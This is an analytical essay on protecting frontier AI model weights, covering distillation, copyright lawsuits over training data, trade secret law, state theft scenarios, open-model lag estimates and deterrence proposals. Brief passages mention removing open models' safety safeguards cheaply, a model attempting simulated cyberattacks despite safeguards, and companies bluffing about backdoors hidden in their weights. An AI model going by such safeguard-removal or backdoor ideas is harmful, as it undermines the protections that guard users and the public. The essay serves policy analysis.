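Protecting the weights matters most before a model's release, when outsiders can't send it requests and so can't distil it. To get its abilities, they would have to steal the weights, get help from an insider or take the ideas behind the model. If Anthropic's account of MiniMax is right, distillation can begin within a day of release. A developer can delay this indefinitely by keeping the model for its own use. Once it releases the model, its security team has to watch how customers use the model's answers as well as who can reach the weights.

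## Does the way training data was gathered undermine these controls?

AI developers trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, pictures and music, often without asking. Critics argue that restrictions on models will fail as restrictions on data did, that anyone can gather the same data and build a similar model, or that companies that took without asking have no standing to object when others take from them. Even if these arguments are right, a guarded server is just as hard to break into, though each argument somewhat weakens the case for other ways of controlling a model.

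### How developers gathered the data

Most training text comes from the open web. A program called a crawler visits pages and saves what it finds, which is known as scraping. Image models learn from similar collections. According to AIPPI, an international association for intellectual property law, the British company Stability AI trained its original Stable Diffusion image generator on billions of images scraped from the internet.

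A website's owner can ask crawlers to leave parts of the site alone by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Many owners did so once they learned what AI companies were collecting. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that within a year, owners had closed off about 5% of the text in one widely used training collection and more than 28% of its most important and actively maintained sources.

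A crawler can still open a page that robots.txt puts off limits. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, Mashable and IGN, claims that OpenAI encouraged site owners to use these files, found that obeying them hindered its work, and reconfigured its crawler to ignore them. Courthouse News reports that Ziff Davis also complained that the crawler's activity spiked on some of its sites after the company had blocked it. These are allegations in a lawsuit, and no court has yet decided whether they are true.

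Publishers have a similar dispute over paywalls. *The Atlantic* reported in November 2025 that Common Crawl, a non-profit whose archive of web pages many AI developers have used, had collected a large number of subscriber-only articles. Common Crawl denied bypassing paywalls.

Developers also wanted books, which are long, edited and coherent. Meta tried to license them from publishers but gave up, partly because this proved harder than expected. According to the US Copyright Office's case summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Meta then downloaded datasets from "shadow libraries", websites that offer books free whether or not they are under copyright. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and later bought printed books in bulk, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. The writers suing OpenAI allege in the Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law*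 (2026) that the company took millions of books without paying, some from the shadow library LibGen.

### Where the lawsuits stand

Most of the American cases depend on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider, among other things, how much the new use differs from the original and whether it harms the market for the original.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which three authors brought in 2024, Judge William Alsup analyzed three of Anthropic's acts separately, as Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025) describes. He held in June 2025 that training language models and scanning printed books were fair use, but that building a "central library" from pirated copies was not.

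Anthropic therefore faced a trial over the pirated copies even though it had won on training. American law allows up to $150,000 in damages per wilfully infringed work, or about $72 billion for 482,000 books. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that this comes to about $3,000 a book and that authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of the books. A second judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. Several appeals followed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), but the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website still listed the first payments for the week of November 23. The agreement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but places no requirements on its models.

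Meta won a ruling on training in the same month, on narrower grounds. Judge Vince Chhabria did not judge the pirated downloads separately from their ultimate purpose, which was to train models. Meta won because the authors who sued had produced too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. According to Contreras (2026), a law professor, Chhabria's view was that such training is usually not fair use and that poor lawyering decided this case.

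The authors are still suing Meta over how it obtained the books. People who download through a file-sharing network often upload pieces to other users at the same time, so Meta may have distributed pirated books as well as copied them. According to AI Law Wiki, the authors' next brief is due on December 11, 2026, and the judge will hear arguments on February 25, 2027. Publishers have also sued Meta separately.

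The largest undecided case is against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Judge Sidney Stein in New York is handling claims from authors, the *New York Times* and other news companies together. On September 4, 2026, both sides asked him to decide the main questions without a trial. The Authors Guild (2026) says that OpenAI and Microsoft pirated books, trained on them and traded them with each other. The news publishers say the companies took 10.8 million articles. OpenAI (2026) asked the court to rule in its favour in the book cases, and it maintains that training is fair use.

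The US government supports OpenAI, and argued in a statement to the court that limiting language models through a misreading of fair use would hold back science and American prosperity (United States, 2026). Sag, a law professor who also filed a brief on OpenAI's side, explains that the government wants courts to judge training separately from any infringing answers a model later gives. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither party. It thinks the training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably isn't. Stein had not ruled by November 2, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

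In September 2026, however, a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had copied material from the publisher Thomson Reuters to build a competing legal research tool (Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026)). The decision doesn't bind Stein, whose court is in a different circuit, and Ross's tool wasn't a general chatbot. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that the *Times* wants Stein to follow the Supreme Court and New York's appeals court rather than recent lower-court rulings.

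### Will restrictions on models fail as restrictions on data did?

The argument from precedent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Website owners and authors relied on restrictions that worked only if other people honoured them.
2. Ordinary users mostly complied, but rich companies that wanted the data took it anyway.
3. The restrictions on AI models are of the same kind.
4. Rich rivals will therefore get the models.

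The first premise is largely right. Ziff Davis argued that robots.txt was a technical barrier that American law forbids people to bypass. Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, rejected this because the file works only if the crawler's builder chooses to obey it. Sookman (2025) quotes an earlier ruling in which Stein compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign. Goldman, in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, says a company accused of scraping could cite the decision as a reason to treat these files as legally irrelevant.

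The second premise needs correcting. Shadow libraries exist because many ordinary people ignore copyright too, and robots.txt is meant for crawlers, not human readers. The companies differed from ordinary people in how much they could collect, what they could build with it and how easily they could pay for it afterwards.

The third premise is false for the main protections around weights. A locked room, an isolated network or a hardware cap on outgoing data does not depend on the attacker's cooperation. A determined attacker may still defeat these barriers, but the history of web scraping is weak evidence of how often, because scrapers rarely faced anything similar. Scrapers also had an easier task. If a fifth of all websites had shut out a crawler, its owner could still have trained on the rest, whereas someone who wants the weights of a particular unreleased model has to get into one of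 the few places that hold them.

The premise is true of an API's terms of service, which distillers reportedly ignore. Technical measures may not help much either when the owner has to deliver the material to the public. In 2026, a Munich court found that Suno, which makes a music generator, had taken songs from YouTube by getting round the site's download restrictions (The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026)). YouTube has to send the music to anyone who wants to hear it, just as an AI developer has to send its customers genuine answers.

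The data cases also weaken confidence in legal penalties as a deterrent. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement equals about two weeks of its spending on computing and infrastructure at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, and the company kept its models. A rich company might conclude that it can take what it needs, build a product and settle later. Using stolen weights would be riskier, because stealing trade secrets is a crime, while scrapers can argue in public that their copying was fair use.

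### Can a rival simply build its own model from public data?

Another objection is that protecting the weights is pointless because most of the training data is public, so a determined company or state can collect the same web pages and books and train an equally good model.

Collecting the data is feasible. RAND chose to study weights instead of training data partly because developers often scrape the data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so it is "less under the exclusive control" of any one company. Authors would also find it much harder to win damages from a foreign intelligence service than from Anthropic.

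However, a rival also needs computing power and training methods, and raw text can be a small part of the cost. If each book cost $20, one copy of every book in the Anthropic settlement would cost less than $10 million, about 2% of what Epoch AI estimates xAI spent on training Grok 4.

Some of the data isn't public either. Developers pay people to write and rate answers, generate artificial training data with their own models, and license private archives. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with the publisher News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. A newcomer can't scrape this data, although it can imitate some of it through distillation. More website owners also object to crawlers now than when the leading companies began, but this will hardly hinder a newcomer that ignores them.

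Replication is nevertheless happening, since the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the closed ones. This limits how long a particular model is worth protecting, but it doesn't make the protection useless in the meantime.

The objection depends on whether others can get the data. How the first company got it doesn't affect that, so the objection would be just as strong if every developer had paid for every page.

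### Do companies that took data have standing to complain?

Many people have little sympathy for AI companies that complain of copying. When OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have distilled its models, Jason Koebler of the news site 404 Media mocked the company. He called it ironic that OpenAI would object to this after gathering data from almost everyone, largely without authorisation. China's Commerce Ministry has also accused American companies of a double standard over distillation.

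Koebler and the ministry's complaint assumes that AI developers took other people's work without asking, and that someone who does that has no standing to object when others do the same. If both are true, developers have no standing to object when rivals copy their models. But Koebler and the ministry were talking about distillation, and applying their argument to stolen weights extends it beyond what they said.

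The first premise accurately describes what happened, but the courts are still deciding whether the taking was wrong. Alsup found nothing unlawful in the training itself. A developer that relies on this view is in an awkward position, because it claims it may learn from other people's published text without permission but forbids others to learn from its models' answers. It can reply that its customers agreed to its terms before they received any answers, while the owner of a crawler often agreed to nothing. That difference matters in contract law, but it probably won't persuade an author whose book a developer downloaded from a pirate site.

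The charge of hypocrisy applies more to complaints about distillation than to complaints about weight theft, because scraping and distillation both use material that its owner makes available to the public. Stealing weights means breaking into a private system or corrupting someone who works there, which most disputes over training data don't involve.

The second premise also confuses whether a person has a right to complain about an act with whether the act does harm. If someone buys explosives with stolen money, the neighbours still want the explosives locked up. RAND makes a similar distinction for AI. Companies have always had a commercial motive to protect their models, but if future models threaten national security, the public has its own interest in keeping them secure. That interest doesn't depend on how the developer behaved. The writers whose books went into a model could be harmed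 by its misuse like anyone else, and a state that stole the weights wouldn't pay them.

This reply applies only to models that would be dangerous if stolen. If a theft would only cost the owner money, the public has much less reason to care, and the charge of hypocrisy still largely holds. Also, a developer that asks for government protection on grounds of public safety can hardly claim that what it does with the model is nobody else's business.

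Resentment over training data could also weaken security in practice, because an engineer who believes a model rightfully belongs to the people whose work it was trained on may be easier for a spy to recruit. Nobody has measured how common that belief is among people with access to weights.

### What the law protects

Trade secret law gives developers their clearest claim to closed weights. US law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to guard it. Training largely on public data doesn't defeat this claim, because the resulting weights are not public. But the law allows competitors to develop the same thing independently or to work it out by studying a product they obtained lawfully, so a rival that trains its own model on the same web pages hasn't stolen a secret. Distillation is harder to classify, since the distiller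 studies a product but may have lied or broken a contract to get access.

The protection also depends on the weights staying secret. If a thief posts them online, the owner can still sue the thief but may have little claim against people who download them later. Copyright would be more useful then, because it still applies after publication.

It is doubtful that copyright protects weights at all. American law requires a human author, and a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 that a picture made by a machine alone doesn't qualify. People choose a model's design and training data, but an automatic process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. A developer could argue that those choices are enough human authorship. Meta claimed copyright in its LLaMA models when it asked the software site GitHub to remove a tool for downloading the leaked weights in 2023, but no court tested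 the claim. The same doubt applies to a model's answers, so a developer that sues over distillation will probably have to rely mainly on its terms of service.

A defendant accused of copying a model might raise the defence of "unclean hands". This defence lets a court refuse to help, usually by denying an order such as an injunction, when the person asking has acted wrongly in the matter before it. The defendant would argue that the weights exist only because the developer infringed other people's copyright. The developer would answer that this is a separate dispute with different people, and courts generally require the misconduct to be closely connected to the claim.

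The developer probably has the better argument in a case of stolen weights, particularly if a judge has found its training lawful or it has already paid the authors. A distiller could draw a closer parallel between the developer's scraping and its own conduct, but it would still have to connect that scraping to the contract it broke. The defence usually doesn't prevent a claim for damages, and it gives no protection against criminal charges, because prosecutors bring those on behalf of the public. A foreign intelligence service is unlikely to appear in court.

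### Do weights contain copies of the works?

Courts in London and Munich reached opposite results on this question within a week of each other in November 2025.

In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. It could not pursue its claim about the training because the training had taken place outside Britain. Getty argued instead that Stability AI had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by making the model available there. Justice Joanna Smith held that the weights were not such a copy. Training had altered them, but she wrote that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

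In Munich, the German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. The court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in a form that people could extract, and held that this memorisation was copying (*GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case summary). According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, both in the model and in its answers, to disclose the revenue they had generated, and to pay compensation. Each breach could bring a fine of up to €250,000. In the later Suno case, the same court compared a model to an MP3 file, which discards some detail but still holds a recognisable recording.

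The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Slaughter and May, a law firm, points out that Getty never argued that the model was or contained a copy of its pictures. Getty argued instead that something could legally be an infringing copy without containing one. The London court therefore didn't have to decide whether the model had memorised pictures, while the Munich court had nine specific texts that the models could reproduce. A model can memorise a few famous lyrics almost perfectly and retain no recognisable trace of most other works.

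Ordinary use is a poor guide to how much a model has memorised. PPC Land (2026) reports that OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, or about one per 830,000 logs. This suggests that customers rarely see verbatim copies in normal use, but most of them never ask for the text of an old article. Testers would have to try to extract particular works to find out what the weights contain.

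Neither ruling is final. Getty obtained permission to appeal, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* places the Court of Appeal hearing in November 2026. MME (2026), a Swiss law firm, reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and the case is now before Munich's higher regional court. It could go on to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which is already considering a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. Digital Policy Alert reports that on November 3, 2026, that court's Advocate General, whose advice doesn't bind the judges, concluded that chatbots' real-time reuse of press articles may infringe publishers' rights.

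A finding that weights contain copies of copyrighted works could put a developer's control of the model at risk. American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and the *New York Times* asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models when it sued in 2023. The finding wouldn't help a thief, though, because anyone who stole the weights would also hold unauthorised copies, and the copyright owners could sue them too.

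These cases may also influence where developers keep their weights. The Munich order forbids OpenAI to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, so a developer that can't remove memorised text might have to keep the whole model elsewhere. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, expects that a Getty win on appeal would affect versions of Stable Diffusion that people in Britain can download. It presumably wouldn't affect a version that runs on servers abroad. Copyright law would then give developers a reason to publish fewer models and keep copies in fewer countries, which would also give thieves fewer places to steal them from.

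## If a leading state could still get in, are the controls worth having?

Controls that a leading state can defeat are still worth having if they keep the weights from everyone else, or if they delay the state until the model has lost much of its value. Their worth depends on how far the thief is behind the owner, what it does with its copy, and how much the controls slow the owner's work.

### The sceptic's case

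If a leading state can get past any AI company's defences, those defences stop only criminals, activists and weaker spy services. The leading state would still get the frontier model, and it has the data centres, engineers and weapons programmes to make the most of it. Second approvals, isolated networks and vetting also slow the developer's researchers, whether or not anyone is attacking. A developer that slows down too much may lose its lead to a competitor with weaker security.

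Weak protection can also give false comfort. A company that believes it can prevent the theft of a dangerous model may build one it would otherwise have decided not to build. A government may plan around a technical lead that a foreign intelligence service has already eliminated by stealing the weights.

Some prominent advocates of tighter security share part of this doubt. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Wang, who was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call "superpower-proof" security implausible and expect the measures it would need to be "ineffective, self-destructive". They still want companies to keep out well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. The sceptic's case is strong against spending heavily to stop a leading state, but much weaker against cheaper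 measures that stop everyone else.

### What partial protection gives

Keeping out weaker attackers limits how many groups hold a copy of the weights, and each holder might let its copy leak. Suppose each holder independently has a 5% chance per year of letting the weights reach the open internet. The chance of a public leak within a year is then 5% with one holder, about 10% with two, and about 40% with ten. A theft by one state is bad for the owner, but it is much less likely to lead to a public leak than thefts by many groups.

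Better defences also make a state choose among its targets. If a company can withstand most standard state operations, the state has to commit one of its few best teams, which then can't attack a military network or another laboratory.

A harder target also gives defenders more chances to notice an attack. If each step of an attack has a 10% chance of raising an alarm, a three-step attack has a 27% chance of raising at least one, and a ten-step attack has a 65% chance. Even an alarm that comes too late to stop the theft is useful, because the owner can close the gap and warn its government that someone else has the model. Detection also partly addresses the worry about false comfort, but only if the company has staff who investigate alarms.

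### How far behind are the followers?

A developer only has to protect a model until others would have matched it anyway. Estimates of how long that takes vary, mostly because they are based on different tests.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a common index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached that score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average across many abilities, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks models can complete. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute for cyber skills.

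Two other sources show how much the choice of test matters. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared DeepSeek's published results for V4 Pro with results on CAISI's own tests, some of which are not public. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private.

| Comparison | Date | Lag behind closed models | Source |
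|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open model | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best open models, average over many abilities | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task completed | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cyber skills | August 2026 | 4–7 months | Semafor |
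| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on DeepSeek's own choice of tests | April 2026 | 2 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on CAISI's tests | April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
| Open models on public benchmarks | Undated | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Open models on private benchmarks | Undated | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models* |

Private tests are probably the better guide to what a thief would gain, since developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. On these tests, the followers seem to be about eight months behind, compared with about three months on the current figure most favourable to them. The gap also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on November 4, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind.

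All these figures compare open models with closed ones already on sale. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a thief who took an unreleased model would gain that extra time too.

The gap could widen or narrow. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. But the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party say it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lead in cyber skills. They cite an American developer's September report that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier.

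Not every Chinese model has come that close. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

### What a delay is worth

If a rival would have matched a model by itself eventually, stealing it gives the rival a head start:

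head start = the rival's lag − the age of the model when it is stolen

If a rival is eight months behind and steals a model one month after training ends, it gains seven months. If it needs six months to get in, it gains only two, and after eight months it gains nothing. With the check on outgoing answers that could stretch a theft to 200 days, this rival would gain about six weeks, even if it began the theft on the day training finished.

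Protection can be valuable even if the state will probably succeed. Suppose the same rival tries once at the end of each month, and each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success. It has a 92% chance of getting the weights within seven months, and its average head start, counting failure as zero, is about 4.9 months. If better controls cut the monthly chance to 10%, the rival still has a 52% chance of getting the weights in that time, but its average head start falls by more than half, to about 2.3 months.

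A stolen model also becomes expensive to use compared with other models that can do the same job. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate is about 75-fold a year at first and slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. They used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found the cheapest model that reached a given score at each date.

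Much of this saving comes from newer models, which someone with an old copy doesn't have. At the average rate, a job that costs $100 on today's cheapest suitable model would cost about $28 six months later, or about $12 at the faster initial rate. A thief selling access to a six-month-old copy would have to compete with those prices.

The estimate tracks prices, which include profit margins, and doesn't measure the cost of training a model. Roodman and Bye also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. And an intelligence service that needs an ability it can't get elsewhere may not care whether a task costs $28 or $100.

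### When an old model is still worth stealing

If a stolen model speeds up the rival's own research, the theft still benefits the rival after the point when it would have caught up anyway. The head-start formula leaves this out. Suppose the model doubles the speed of research. A rival that steals it after one month does 14 months' worth of research in the next seven. When the stolen copy goes out of date, the rival's own work is seven months further on than it would have been, and the rival keeps that progress.

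Larger speed-ups make even a late theft valuable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out that if AI carried out AI research by itself and made it ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. At that rate, a rival that stole a model only two months before catching up on its own could do 20 months' work in that time, a gain of 18 months. The owner would be speeding up too, so the rival would probably fall further behind and the stolen model would stay ahead of the rival's own for longer. Delay would still help, but a single successful theft could matter for years.

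People disagree about how close this is. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, asked AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and his colleagues think AI is much better at tasks whose results are easy to check. But even a model that can't do a whole research project may save the thief a lot of time by writing and testing the code.

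Obsolescence also gives little protection against a thief who needs the model only briefly. A military might use a stolen model for a few weeks to look for flaws in an enemy's systems, and the flaws it found could stay useful long after the model was obsolete.

### What would a state do with its copy?

A state that has stolen a frontier model has good reason to keep the theft secret. If the owner found out, it could look for the way in and close it. The victim's government might retaliate, and a third country might try to steal the copy. The thief also can't be sure that the model is safe to use. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that companies announce that they have hidden backdoors in their weights, whether or not it is true, so that a thief has to worry about exposing itself. Bluffing would be easy, though it might also worry the company's customers.

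The need for secrecy limits how much a state can gain from stolen weights, because every additional user might reveal the theft. A spy agency could run the model for a small group on a closed network. To use it throughout the economy, the government would have to explain where it came from, or pass it to a favoured company that could present the results as its own.

China has a reason to let AI spread, since its State Council has called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House Homeland Security Committee. But the committee also says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If so, it would probably guard a stolen model that was better than its own at least as closely. An accidental leak may be a greater danger than deliberate release, because the thief's security may be no better than the victim's.

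Running a stolen model widely takes a great deal of computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is only one of China's sites, but its capacity alone would be plenty for espionage. A state that wanted thousands of copies doing research all day would be more limited, and would have to take the chips away from its own companies.

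By holding Chinese developers back, chip controls make a stolen American model more valuable to them, but the controls also leave them fewer chips to run it on. A thief can avoid the shortage by breaking into the American company's systems and running the model there, so the company has to watch for unauthorised use as well as copying.

### What strict security costs

The most obvious drawback of security controls is that they slow research. A developer slowed by 10% loses about 1.2 months of progress in a year. In the example above, better controls cut the rival's average head start by about 2.6 months. If the developer trains one model worth stealing each year, a 10% slowdown is worthwhile, but a 20% slowdown cancels almost all of the gain. The slowdown also helps competitors who steal nothing. A developer therefore has reason to start with measures that hardly affect researchers, such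 as finding forgotten copies of the weights and guarding the building, before it restricts the work itself.

Excluding foreign staff could do more harm. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. Dismissing them would send skilled people abroad, where rivals could lawfully hire them. Checks on the few people who can reach the weights would do far less harm than a company-wide rule based on nationality.

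Strict secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Independent researchers can't examine a model that never leaves an isolated building, and employees who see something dangerous may be afraid to report it because the company could treat them as leakers. Giving outside reviewers access could reduce this problem, but the company would have to vet each of them.

Finally, secrecy gives more power to the people inside. If a company keeps its most capable model for its own use, a few executives and perhaps some officials decide what it does, and hardly anyone else would know if they misused it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that a state with sole control of a vastly superior AI could create an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Making a model hard to steal doesn't protect against an irresponsible owner, but some controls do make it harder for an owner to abuse the model secretly,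 such as requiring several people to approve sensitive uses and letting outsiders inspect the records.

### State-proof security first

Some people who work on AI safety want security that would probably defeat a top-priority state operation to be in place before any company builds a model that greatly speeds up AI research. They want it to protect research methods as well as the weights, and to prevent unauthorised use of the model. Their case is strongest if a single theft could set off rapid progress in the thief's laboratories, because then a delay of a few months would not be enough.

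The main difficulty is that a company that stops to build such defences may be overtaken by a less careful one, which then becomes the better target. Anthropic gives this as its reason for not acting alone. Supporters can reply that governments could apply the same requirement to every leading developer, and that companies can prepare the buildings and hardware now without slowing current research. That reply works within one country but does less about a foreign competitor, unless that competitor's government also fears losing control of its models.

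### Deterrence between states, barriers against everyone else

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would rather not try to hide everything from a superpower. They expect great powers to restrain each other through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each side can sabotage the other's data centres, so neither can expect to complete a project that would give it permanent dominance. They describe responses that escalate from spying to cyberattacks to physical strikes, and they think fortifying data centres would make the standoff less stable.

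They use weight security mainly to keep dangerous models from terrorists, who are harder to deter than states and, they think, far more likely to make biological weapons. They think publicly releasing a model that could help make such weapons might be far worse than a rival state stealing it. On this view, a control that stops everyone except a leading state still achieves most of its purpose.

Deterrence works badly, however, if states can't see what they are trying to deter. A government that secretly stole a model and ran it on a closed network might make a lot of progress before its rivals noticed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can answer that very large projects need data centres that satellites can see, and they propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules. But no government has agreed to such inspections, and threatening to bomb data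 centres could start the kind of conflict the threat is meant to prevent.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. Writing with Bommasani in 2026, they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want governments and institutions to put much more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand misuse whoever has the models.

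Abilities spread quickly, which weakens the case for the controls. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. Weight security can't keep an ability scarce for long if others can soon run something similar at home.

But resilience takes time to build, and attackers may be quicker. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model had turned security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users received the update. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that power and water systems often go unrepaired for years, and that an engineered virus spreads much faster than anyone can develop a cure. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can give defenders valuable time, although they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.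 Weight security fits their approach if defenders use the few extra months it provides to make repairs.

### The case for open weights

Advocates of open weights think the larger danger is a few companies deciding who may use AI. Mozilla points to a New Zealand broadcaster that built speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and to a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its training data and code. The makers own these models, so no supplier can withdraw them or raise the price.

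Releasing the weights of a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe is hard to defend, because nobody can take them back. The House Homeland Security Committee says the safeguards on Z.ai's latest model can be removed for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards, even when left in place, didn't stop it from attempting the cyberattacks in their tests.

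Advocates can reply that most useful open models are nowhere near that dangerous, and that defenders need good models they can run privately. The argument supports a limit on publishing the few models that are exceptionally capable of harm, which is close to the agreement Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose for virology models. It doesn't justify guarding closed weights poorly, because a state that steals a model and keeps it secret gives no one else the benefits of openness, including the broadcaster in New Zealand.
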